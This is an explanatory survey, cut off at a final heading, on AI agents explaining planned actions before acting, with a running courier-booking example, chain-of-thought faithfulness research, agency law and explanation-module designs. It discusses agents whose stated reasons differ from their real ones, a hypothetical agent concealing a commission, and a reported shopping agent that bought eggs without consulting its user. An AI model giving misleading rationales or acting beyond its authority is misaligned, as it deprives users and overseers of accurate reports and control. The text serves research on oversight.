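# Explaining an AI agent's decision before it acts: turning reasoning traces into readable language

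## What an explanation before action is

An explanation before action, or *ex ante* explanation, is an account of what an AI agent is about to do and why, given to a person while they can still stop or change the action. Most research on explainable AI has instead studied *post hoc* explanations, which come after the system produces an output. Explaining afterward does little harm when the output is a label on a photograph, which a person can ignore. But agents spend money, send messages and delete files, and some of these actions are irreversible.

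An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions. According to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent also makes plans, adapts to uncertain outcomes and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. Most recent agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text one word-fragment, or token, at a time. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the reasoning engine of a larger program. One part of that program takes in the request, the model works out what to do, and another part calls outside tools and services.

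*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a sequence (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes and oₜ is what it then observes. An ex ante explanation must come after sₜ and before aₜ. It cannot draw on oₜ, which does not exist yet, so it differs from a post hoc explanation in content as well as timing.

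An agent's *reasoning trace* is the record it produces while deciding. In a language model, the trace is a *chain of thought*, the text that the model writes before its answer or action. The model generates each new sentence from everything before it, so the chain of thought can influence the action as well as describe it. Older, symbolic agents leave a different kind of trace. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) deals with an agent that follows rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. When a person asks the agent why it did something, a program looks up the relevant rules and actions and fits them into sentence templates. The explanation cites the rules that govern the agent, whereas a chain of thought is not guaranteed to state what determined the model's action.

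An *explanation module* is the part of a system that turns a trace or an internal state into language for a person. One reason to have one is that traces can be very long. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) found that a trace and its instructions could together exceed 250,000 tokens, the length of a couple of novels. Their module condenses the trace into a structured report and then into a short narrative. It runs after the agent has acted, and it uses the agent's *next* action to infer what the agent treated as settled. A version for use beforehand would therefore have to start from a proposed action.

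### The urgent document

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) examines what builders of software agents can learn from the law on human agents. One example begins with a human assistant who, at 3 p.m., has to get a document to an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the US Postal Service $75.

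Desai and Riedl then give the same instruction to an AI agent, which also chooses the most expensive courier. In the plainest version, the user gets only a confirmation that the document was sent by FedEx, with a tracking number and a cost of $150 but no explanation of the price. The confirmation gives the arrival time as before 10:00 a.m., but the deadline was 9:00, so the user can't tell whether the document will be on time.

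The user learns from a post hoc explanation that the agent chose FedEx because the instruction stressed urgency and set no price limit. The user can then judge whether that was a reasonable reading of the request, try to cancel, or word the next request better, but may not get the $150 back.

In the third version, the agent gives the same reasons before it takes any step it cannot reverse. The user reads that the agent intends to use FedEx, at $150, because the matter is urgent and nobody mentioned a budget. The user then replies with a price limit. At the prices in the human version, a limit of $120 would rule out FedEx and leave the other two options. Desai and Riedl also imagine the user asking the agent to consider customer ratings. A careful user might also notice the 10:00 a.m. time.

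An explanation before action gives the user a reason, which a request for permission alone does not. Desai and Riedl note that OpenAI meant its Operator agent to ask before any significant or irreversible action. A yes-or-no prompt lets the user stop a purchase, but without a reason the user has no hint of what to correct. Desai and Riedl also distinguish their idea from general warnings about a system's biases before use, and from demonstrations in which a robot shows its plan without justifying it.

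### When it can come

An agent works on a task over time, so an explanation can come at different moments, whereas a classifier has one output and there is little choice about when to explain it. Desai and Riedl list several possible moments for an agent and leave the choice among them as an open research question.

- **During planning.** The agent is still comparing couriers. The user could learn that it is treating price as unlimited and correct that before it settles on anything, at the risk of reading about plans that the agent later drops.
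- **After planning, before execution.** Courier, price and reason are all on the table and no money has moved. The price-limit version of the example belongs here.
- **After each action, or after some of them.** The agent reports once it has collected quotes, again once it has booked, and so on.
- **At the end of the whole sequence.** The user gets one complete account and can act on it only by trying to reverse what happened or by changing future instructions.

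An explanation can be both post hoc and ex ante. If an agent explains its decision after collecting quotes but before paying, the explanation is post hoc for the quotes and ex ante for the payment. Its timing should be judged relative to the step that nobody can undo.

A second, more important complication is that an ex ante explanation comes before the action but usually after the decision. In the courier example this is by design, since the agent has already chosen FedEx when it explains itself. Less obviously, an agent may have made its choice before writing any reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a paper on models that receive images and instructions and output decisions, contrasts "think-then-act" with "decide-then-explain". In the first, the model writes its reasoning before deciding, and the decision depends on that text. In the second, the text is a commentary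 on a decision already made. In both cases, the person may read the text before the action happens.

How often language models decide before they reason depends heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and forced it to answer. When the model had to select one tool from a fixed set, its answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the last in about 87 to 99% of cases, depending on the model. On mathematics problems with numeric answers, that happened in only 8 to 31% of cases. Choosing a courier looks more like selecting a tool. However, the test shows only what the model would have picked if interrupted, and some answers may have stayed the same because one tool was the obvious fit.

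A different method gives similar evidence for tool use. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on two models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally, to predict whether each model would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the classifier scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a contrasting result for a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Its decision was hard to read from activations until near the end of the reasoning, when the score rose to 0.976. When the model had to decide without reasoning, the score was 0.997 from the start. So a decision can form during the chain of thought, but reading the chain of thought before the action does not reveal whether it did.

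This affects whether the reason on the screen is the agent's actual reason for its choice, though the user can still stop the payment.

### From computation to reader

Four steps have to go right before the user understands why the agent plans to use FedEx. The agent's *computation* produces the choice. The *trace* records reasons for it. The explanation module *translates* the trace into a sentence or two. The *reader* then forms a belief about what the agent is doing. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

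Suppose the agent, in its computation, treats "urgent" as "cost doesn't matter" and picks FedEx for that reason, and that the trace, the message and the user's understanding all match that computation. The explanation is then accurate and understood, but the user does not want that choice. This is the failure that an explanation before action can repair, because the user can correct the choice with one short reply.

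Suppose the agent chose FedEx because it was first in its list of tools, but wrote in its chain of thought that it did so because the document was urgent. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information in the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful when it takes a shortcut that bypasses it. When the reasoning is unfaithful, the user may correct the wrong thing. If they reply that the document is not so urgent after all, the agent may well pick FedEx again, because urgency was only the stated reason. A firm price limit is safer because it rules out the $150 option whatever the real cause was.

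The translation can go wrong even when the trace is good. For example, the trace might show that UPS would also arrive in time for $100, but the module might tell the user that only FedEx can meet the deadline. Vineis and colleagues measured this kind of loss. They had people determine from the original traces what a correct structured report should contain, then scored two ways of producing that report with the same language model. For an agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, their step-by-step procedure recovered 0.904 of the content on average, while asking the model to fill in the whole report at once recovered 0.075. Any discrepancy in an item counted as an error, and the averages come from 12 and 11 traces, but the gap is far too wide for these limitations to explain it.

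A reader can draw a wrong conclusion even from an accurate explanation. Suppose the module correctly reports that the agent chose FedEx because the delivery is urgent and there is no price limit. The user concludes that the cheaper couriers would be late, which the explanation didn't include, and approves the payment. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people follow the causes in a chain of thought. They removed sentences one at a time from models' reasoning on simple arithmetic problems and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. Then they asked 80 people, all with university degrees, to pick the influential sentence out of four. The participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A two-line message about a courier is much easier to follow than the raw reasoning they read, but the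 result suggests that people readily find a story in fluent text.

### Faithful, accurate, plausible

Three terms describe how good an explanation is, and each refers to a different part of this chain. *Faithfulness* is how far a trace or an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. *Translation accuracy* is how far the explanation matches the trace, whether or not the trace is faithful. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, Vineis and colleagues call their explanations "trace-faithful", by which they mean translation accuracy as defined here.

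They differ in the courier example if, as supposed earlier, the agent chose FedEx because it was first in the list, while the reasons in the trace are urgency and the missing price limit.

| Explanation the user sees | Faithful? | Accurate to the trace? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx, because it is urgent and there is no price limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| FedEx, because no other courier can arrive by 9 | No | No | Yes |
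| FedEx, because it was first in the list | Yes | No | Hardly |

The user would probably reject the only true one.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping faithfulness and plausibility strictly apart. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argued that people cannot check faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so it is more sensible to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

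Some systems are designed to give plausible explanations. *Rationalization* (2017) treated explanation as translating a game-playing agent's internal state into English. Its model learned from remarks people made while playing *Frogger*, and it explained the agent's moves as if a human had made them. These explanations are *rationales*, reasons that would justify the action to a person but may not have caused it. Desai and Riedl write that users can inspect chains of thought to find errors in the reasoning, but should still regard them as rationales.

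Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds another measure, *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to mistakes, but they would learn nothing true about how it works. The courier message is a milder case. If the courier and price in it are correct, the user can set a limit and save money even when the reason given is false.

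## The argument for explaining first, and what faithfulness requires

Nobody can spell out every detail of a task they delegate. American agency law deals with this through *implied authority*. An agent may do what they reasonably believe the principal, the person they act for, has consented to, even if the principal never mentioned it. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant who chose FedEx probably had implied authority, since the boss stressed urgency and gave no other directions. If the assistant had paid the $150 out of pocket, the boss would have to reimburse them.

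These rules settle who bears the cost of a misunderstanding only after the money is gone. A principal who gives an agent a lot of discretion has to accept any reasonable choice, even if they later regret giving so much. Human agents can prevent this by checking with the principal when they are unsure how far their authority goes or what exactly to do. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to do something similar.

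Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and look for engineering that would prevent them. They do not propose applying the law to software directly, because software isn't deterred by the penalties a human agent may face for overstepping, such as losing pay, being sued or having to cover the cost of a deal. A principal can require either kind of agent to pass on information, but they think software has an advantage here because it has much less room to disobey than a human does. So a developer could have the agent explain how it understands the task before every step it cannot reverse.

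"Little room" is optimistic for an agent built on a language model. Desai and Riedl themselves cite a *Washington Post* reporter whose Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery. The agent was meant to consult him, but he said it never did.

When the explanation arrives in time, the user can correct a misreading, narrow the instruction or object to the plan. Desai and Riedl connect this to *contestability*, the ability to inspect, understand and, if necessary, reverse an agent's action. Before the agent acts there is nothing to reverse, so the user can contest the plan with a reply instead of a refund claim. They also see a benefit for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. Alignment training mostly teaches general principles such as helpfulness and honesty, while an explanation lets the agent adjust to one person's preferences.

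Too much checking would frustrate users, so Desai and Riedl want research on when an agent should ask for clarification at the start and when it should ask for confirmation just before acting. A question at the start ("Is there a price limit?") avoids wasted planning, but the agent has to notice that something is unclear. An agent that confidently takes "urgent" to mean "at any price" would never ask, but the user can still spot the misreading if the agent explains its plan.

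Another of their examples is harder, because explaining first reveals a conflict of interest only if the agent discloses its real reason. A user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450, and the agent pays $350 when another seller has the same model for $300. The company behind the agent may earn a commission from the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user sees a price well under the limit and has no reason to object. An explanation that mentioned the commission would expose the problem, but "a good price, well under your limit" would probably win approval.

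Desai and Riedl regard chains of thought as rationales, so they doubt that an explanation should imply liability. If the courier agent wrote that it ignored the price because nobody set a limit, that would not, on their view, decide whether the agent exceeded its authority or whether its developer was at fault. They expect companies to need logs for litigation. In the phonograph case, a log of the offers the agent retrieved could show whether the $300 one was among them.

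### Before the decision or before the action

In data-protection law, *ex ante* explanation had an older and narrower meaning. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) examined the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation shortly before it took effect. The paper distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it.

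Wachter and colleagues used credit scoring as an example. Before the system scores an applicant, its provider can tell her what types of data it considers, what the score is for and how lenders may use it. Afterward, the provider can also tell her which of her own data counted and how heavily. They held that an explanation before the decision "can logically address only system functionality", because nobody can know the reasons for a decision that has not been made. They made an exception for simple models that the provider fully discloses, since an applicant could then work out the reasons for her score in advance.

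They used this point against a popular reading of the regulation. The regulation requires organizations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and many commentators took this as a right to have individual decisions explained. But the duty applies when an organization collects the data, before it has decided anything, so Wachter and colleagues argued that it could cover only how the system works in general. Article 22(3) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but the right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. On this reading, a person could contest a decision but would have no right to know the reasons for it.

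The logical limit does not apply to an agent that plans and then acts, because its decision and its action are separate events. Wachter and colleagues use "before" to mean before the decision, while Desai and Riedl use it to mean before the action. Once the agent has chosen FedEx, it can explain that specific decision and hold off booking for as long as the user needs. In Wachter and colleagues' 2017 terms, this explanation comes *after* a specific decision, but it reaches the user before the decision has any effect. A lender could do the same by withholding a score until the applicant had seen the reasons for it.

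Explaining first avoids this problem only for decisions that are already in the plan. If FedEx has no pickup that afternoon, the agent has to decide again, and the explanation the user approved does not cover the new choice. The agent could at most have described a general rule beforehand, such as taking the next fastest courier, which is close to an explanation of system functionality.

Explaining a decision before acting on it does not make the explanation more accurate. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* describes after-the-fact explanations of complex models as approximations of the model's reasoning. They may be wrong or create misplaced trust, which makes them a weak basis for overturning an unfair decision. An agent's account of a plan it has already settled on can have the same faults, so explanations given before an action need a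 separate standard of faithfulness.

### Does the decision go through the reasoning?

The view of faithfulness in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, that the prompt should reach the answer through the chain of thought and not by a shortcut, leads to three conditions. For a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who reads only the chain of thought can tell what the answer will be.
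- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the reader knows the chain of thought, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

Suppose an agent always picks the first courier in its tool list, which is part of its prompt. FedEx and UPS each come first half the time. The agent always writes that the delivery is urgent and there is no price limit, so a fast courier is best. Someone who reads only this reasoning has to guess between two equally likely couriers, so H(A | C) is 1 bit. The tool list removes all the uncertainty, so I(P; A | C) is also 1 bit. If a researcher rewrites the reasoning, the agent still picks the first courier. The agent therefore fails all three conditions.

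Now suppose the agent ends its reasoning with the name of the first courier on the list and then books whichever courier it has named. The text fully determines the booking, so H(A | C) and I(P; A | C) both fall to zero. If a researcher swaps the name in the text, the booking changes too. The agent now meets all three conditions, even though it still chose the courier by list order and the text still gives urgency as the reason. The conditions can show that a decision passes through the text, but not that the reasons in the text are the real ones. To test those reasons, a researcher would have to change the sentence about urgency, let the agent finish its reasoning again and see whether it names a different courier.

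Robots and cars need a definition of faithfulness that also covers what the system perceives. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study driving models that turn camera images into a path for the car. They treat the trace as a chain of variables, o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a. Here o is what the car observes, z₁ describes the scene, z₂ justifies a maneuver, z₃ names it and a is the path. In a faithful model, each variable depends only on the one before it, so the trace determines the action.

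One of their scenes has a fallen tree blocking the car's lane. The model might generate a trace stating that a tree is in the way and the next lane is clear (z₁), that the car should go around the tree (z₂) and that it will change lanes (z₃). *Behavioral* faithfulness concerns whether these parts are consistent. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs: o with z₁, z₁ with z₂, z₂ with z₃, and the path with both z₃ and z₂. Each pair scores 1 if consistent and 0 if not, and the trace's score is the product. If the path leads around the tree, all five pairs can pass, which gives a score of 1. If the path leads straight on, the last two pairs fail and the score is 0.

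*Mechanistic* faithfulness concerns causes, so testing it requires an intervention. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, someone overwrites the maneuver "lane keeping" with "turn right". The path must then turn right, without the original image influencing it back toward lane keeping. In the tree scene, the equivalent would be to overwrite the lane change with "keep lane" in a simulator. If the car still went around the tree, the image would have determined the path rather than the text, even with a perfect consistency score. Foutter and colleagues show that a mechanistically faithful model always passes the consistency checks if the checks are free of error. An inconsistent trace therefore reveals unfaithfulness, but an unfaithful model can also pass.

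A user who reads an explanation before approving an action can check whether the reason fits the proposed action and what they know of the situation, but they cannot edit the agent's reasoning to see whether the action changes.

Both definitions are very strict if taken literally. Foutter and colleagues call theirs a strong assumption, since the exact path would have to follow from the words "change lanes", without using the image again to judge how far away the tree is. A courier agent that copies the delivery address straight from the prompt also has a shortcut around its reasoning, though a harmless one. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of an action the reasoning should account for. For the courier agent, these would be the company and the price, while the address can come from anywhere as long as it is correct.

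*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) instead measures faithfulness by how much a chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs, compared with predicting without it. Suppose the user reads that the agent chose FedEx because the document was urgent, and predicts that it would choose a cheaper courier for one that could wait. If the agent actually chose by list order, it would stay with FedEx, and the explanation would have made the prediction worse. This definition comes closest to what the user needs before the agent acts, because anyone who corrects an instruction is predicting how the agent will respond to the new one.

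### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Replacing any step with its opposite must change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The text must include every causally important factor, though it can leave out the rest of the computation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound.

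The last condition, soundness, is odd because a model that reasons badly but reports its reasoning accurately is still faithful. Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", yet they describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. The first condition is the most useful addition here. It rules out an explanation that cites urgency when the agent chose a courier by list order, because changing the stated reason to "the delivery is not urgent" would lead to the same booking.

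Barez and colleagues mainly argue that a language model processes information in many places at once, while a chain of thought is a single line of words. To find the square root of 144, a model might recall the answer, work it out and match it to similar problems, all in parallel. A chain of thought can describe at most one of these routes. They conclude that text will often omit things that influenced the answer, whatever the model's size or training. They acknowledge that the evidence about these internal processes comes mainly from smaller models.

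They consider some kinds of unfaithful reasoning worse than others. If something in the prompt biases the model and the text gives other reasons for the answer, they call the text actively misleading. The list-order agent is an example. In another case, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment and gets the right perimeter. They consider that text partially useful because the answer is right, even though the written reasoning is wrong. If a model relies partly on a memorized shortcut that it never mentions, they call the text "lossy, not false" and accept it as useful after validation.

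Barez and colleagues also worry about how researchers use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on the subject, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's real computation. For medical AI, it was 14 of 35 papers. They still support using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but they want researchers who claim that a chain of thought explains a model to test its faithfulness and report the results alongside the claim.

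One reply is that an explanation can help people without being faithful. In the first version of their paper, Barez and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The doctor can still check the diagnosis against the textbook reasoning. But Barez and colleagues argue that such explanations invite too much trust when the stakes are high and can hide biases in how the model actually decides.

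The reply is stronger for explanations before an action. The courier message can prompt the user to set a price limit even if the reason it gives is false, because nobody had in fact set one. But a rationale can reveal only the misunderstandings that show up in it. The phonograph buyer could not learn about the commission from "a good price, well under your limit". A strange rationale is therefore a good reason to stop an agent, but a sensible one is weak evidence that the agent chose for proper reasons.

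A more optimistic reply is that on hard problems the chain of thought is part of the computation, because models often fail without it. Barez and colleagues take this as a reason to judge faithfulness task by task. This argument is less reassuring for a decision like choosing a courier, because reasoning rarely changed the models' answers in the tool-selection tests described earlier.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. Researchers often add a hint to a prompt and call the chain of thought unfaithful if it never mentions a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any readable account of a distributed computation has to leave things out, so the text may be incomplete without being false. The hint may also have changed the answer by changing the written reasoning, in which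 case the answer did depend on that reasoning.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete one can be useful. They disagree partly about whether an explanation must be complete to count as faithful. Someone about to approve a payment needs to know about factors that would change their reply, such as a commission, but not about most of the arithmetic behind a price comparison.

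### What argument cannot settle

These arguments show that a chain of thought can misrepresent a decision, but they cannot show how often this happens. The frequency varies between models, and newer ones are not reliably better. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes developers' audits that consistently find unfaithful reasoning, though results improve for more powerful models. It also cites OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which suggested that the model's chains of thought were less faithful in some scenarios than those of a previous-generation model.

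A faithful trace may not be enough for whoever has to check it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats this as a separate empirical question. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, and it depends on the observer as well as the text. A monitor can fail because the trace is unfaithful or because the task is too difficult for that monitor to judge. Similarly, a user who can easily assess a courier's price may have no idea whether an agent's reason for changing a server's security settings is good.

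Desai and Riedl's proposal also assumes that users will read the explanation, notice what is wrong and reply in a way that fixes it. They acknowledge that researchers have not settled what makes an explanation useful for contesting a decision.

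## How explanation modules are built

An explanation module can only translate what it has access to. A symbolic agent stores its goals and rules in a form that a program can read. A neural network trained to play a game stores only numbers, so researchers have trained a second network to describe its moves, or fitted a simpler model to its behavior and described that model instead. An agent built on a language model writes text as it works, and the module can show this text or prompt the agent to write it in a fixed format.

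The courier decision shows how the systems differ. In the version used here, the agent is about to book FedEx because it was first in the list, and all three couriers would deliver by 9 a.m. None of the researchers tested their systems on couriers, so the courier messages only illustrate how each system would handle this booking.

### Rules and goals turned into sentences

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues tried out the templates in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* on a simulated shopping robot. Its user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one of them. It could also walk out without paying. The robot follows two rules in temporal logic:

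1. ⟨o⟩. **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
2. ⟨o⟩. **F** (leave ∧ holding(o))

**G** means "always", **F** means "eventually", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The ⟨o⟩ means that the robot counts the objects for which it breaks the rule. Rule 1 forbids leaving the store with anything the robot hasn't bought. Rule 2 says the robot should leave with as many objects as possible. Rule 1 has the higher priority, so no number of wanted objects can justify stealing one. The robot computes the plan that breaks its rules least, which is to pick up the glasses, buy them and leave.

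When the user asks why something happened, the program first checks that it did. For example, if the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the program replies that the robot bought the glasses. If the event did happen, the program looks for another course of action that would have avoided it. If there is none, it replies that avoiding the event was impossible. If there is one, it compares how badly each course breaks the rules. For example, if the user asks why the robot didn't leave with both objects, the program replies that the robot could have, but only by breaking more important rules. The user can then ask which rules and learn that the robot would have had to steal the glasses.

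A separate procedure writes the sentences. For rule 1, it uses the action, leaving the store, as the main verb. It attaches the other conditions as clauses beginning with "while" and "which", replaces the logical variable with "any thing", and puts the negation on the verb. In the resulting sentence, the robot does not "leave the store while holding any thing which I have not bought". The wording is stiff, but each part corresponds to a part of the rule.

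The robot's reply about a tie is the most useful one for the courier case. When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them, "and that would not have broken more important rules". It could just as well have bought the watch. A courier agent whose only rule is to deliver by 9 a.m. would give the same kind of reply about FedEx. It could describe booking UPS if the user asked what it would have done instead, and it would list only the deadline if the user asked for its rules. The user would learn that none of the agent's rules favors FedEx and that it needs a rule about price, but not that FedEx was first in the list.

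Kasenberg and colleagues had 89 people read five short dialogues and rate them. Some saw the full explanations, some saw vague replies such as "The alternative was impossible", and some saw the same content with the logic barely translated. Those who saw the full explanations rated them easier to understand than the other groups rated theirs, and agreed more strongly that they understood how the robot makes decisions. They also trusted the robot more than those who saw the barely translated logic did, but the difference in trust between the full explanations and the vague replies fell just short of significance (p = .060). The study measured how well people felt they understood the robot and did not ask them to predict what it would do next.

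The system assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that the robot has found the best possible plan under its rules, so it can't explain cases where the alternative would have been better. A bug that made the courier agent break its own price rule would produce such a case. The translation also covers only a small part of the logic. However, the method doesn't require the action to have happened, so when outcomes are certain, the program could compare the plans before the robot carries one out.

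### What the agent recorded when it chose

*AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, takes explanations from a record of what the agent did at each step, without assuming that the agent chose the best plan. It works with belief-desire-intention agents, whose programs state what the agent believes, what it wants and which plans it can use. Each plan has a goal that triggers it, a condition that must hold and a list of steps.

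During a run, the agent reports its beliefs, goals, selected plans and actions to a separate program, the explainer, which stores them with time stamps. When someone asks why the agent performed an action, the explainer collects three kinds of factors:

- **Desires** are the goals behind the plans that led to the action.
- **Beliefs** are the conditions that allowed the agent to use those plans, or ruled out others. They also include what the action itself required, minus anything that earlier steps had already ensured.
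- **Valuings** are preferences, recorded when several plans were possible and the agent preferred one.

The example is a cleaning robot that checks a series of locations and picks up garbage. Asked about an action at time 2, the explainer returns a list with entries such as "ccond garbage(r1)@2", "desire carry_to@2" and "ncond not(garbage(r1))@2". This means the robot believed there was garbage where it stood and wanted to carry it away. It did not use its plan for moving on because that plan requires the location to be free of garbage. The time stamps matter because the robot picks up garbage many times, for the same general reason but under different conditions.

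A template or a language model must still turn the list into sentences. Winikoff and colleagues plan to connect the explainer to ChatBDI, which lets people talk with such agents through a language model. For the cleaning example, they converted the robot's record into the explainer's format by hand and did not test the explanations on users.

The courier decision shows that this design can produce a true explanation that leaves out why the agent chose FedEx over UPS. Suppose the agent has one plan for each courier, and each plan requires that the courier can deliver by 9. Jason, the agent language that Winikoff and colleagues use, goes through the plans in order and takes the first that applies. If the FedEx plan is first, the agent chooses FedEx because of the list order. The explainer would report that the agent wanted to deliver the document and believed that FedEx could deliver it in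 time. It also reports earlier plans that did not apply, but there are none before FedEx. In Jason, it reports a preference only if the program supplies extra information about preferences.

The more general version of the model can treat the order of plans as a preference. The user would then read that the agent preferred FedEx to UPS, which sounds like a judgment about the two companies. It would be better to say that FedEx was the first courier that met the deadline, which the explainer could easily do because it already stores the order of the plans.

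AgentSpeaX explains past actions, so a question about an action not yet in the record returns nothing. However, the goals and conditions date from when the agent selected its plan, before it acted. A builder could call the explainer then and hold back the booking until the user replied.

Symbolic explanations become less reliable when a neural network supplies the symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes a system that analyzes videos of people handling objects. Neural networks detect hands and objects, and a program converts their output into relations, such as whether a hand touches a cup. Rules then infer the current action and predict the next one. Templates can turn the relations behind each inference into sentences. If the networks wrongly detect contact, the sentence will accurately report the relation the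 rules used, but that relation will be false. The system attaches confidence scores to its relations, which can at least warn the reader. A courier agent has the same weakness if a language model interprets "urgent" as "any price" before a rule picks the courier.

### Translating moves into human speech

Most agents that learn by playing have no rules to look up, so Ehsan, Riedl and their colleagues treated explanation as translation. They used the game *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river without hitting obstacles.

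*Rationalization* used recordings of 12 people thinking aloud as they played a game. The players matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs, too few to train a network. The researchers therefore wrote a grammar that generated similar sentences for any situation in the game, and trained the network on those. One half of the network encoded the situation and the move as numbers, and the other half generated a sentence from those numbers word by word.

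On three maps, the network's sentences matched the right grammar rule 69 to 80% of the time, compared with 17 to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. A match meant only that the sentence resembled one the grammar would generate for that situation, not that it gave the agent's reason. The network also received the state of the game after the move, so a version that explains moves in advance would have to predict that state.

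In the next study, *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the grammar with more human speech. They built a version of *Frogger* that paused for ten seconds after every move to record the player's explanation. The game transcribed the explanation, and the player could edit it. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 examples. The researchers trained one network on the 7 × 7 squares around the frog. They trained another on the whole board, randomly masking a fifth of the squares so that the network would not depend too much on any one of them.

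They then showed five videos of moves to 128 people, split into two groups, one for each network. Each move came with three rationales: one from the network, one human remark that three researchers had agreed was the best, and one random human remark. People rated each rationale on whether it gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The networks' rationales scored higher than the random remarks on all four measures, but lower overall than the best human ones. The whole-board network received higher ratings than the other, although no group compared the two directly.

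A random remark is an easy baseline to beat because it may mention a car that isn't there. One participant lost confidence in the narrow-view network because it made the same kind of mistake. Spelling mistakes could help, however, because some participants took them as a sign that a human had written the rationale.

Ehsan and colleagues state that their rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process of an agent", but they still expect the rationales to give people some insight into why the agent acted. The rating studies cannot show that this insight is real. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), which used the same kind of ratings, people rated how well the rationales explained "why the agent behaved as it did", even though human players had made the moves in the videos and there was no AI decision to explain.

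People like such explanations. In the *Rationalization* study, 53 people watched three robots perform the same task identically, both succeeding and failing. One gave rationales, one announced only its next move, and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave rationales received the most first-place rankings. One participant said the robot's remarks let them get into its mind. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, describes this first stage as an existence proof that a network could generate satisfactory rationales.

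A courier version of the translator would learn from human assistants explaining their bookings. For an urgent document and FedEx, it might write: "It has to be there in the morning, so I'm going with FedEx to be safe." It would write the same about an agent that picks the first courier in the list, an agent that ignores prices and an agent whose developer earns a commission from FedEx, because it receives only the situation and the action. Readers therefore can't tell from the explanations whether two agents that took the same action in the same situation had different reasons. The message also gives no evidence about how the agent would respond to a budget.

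### A simpler model of the agent

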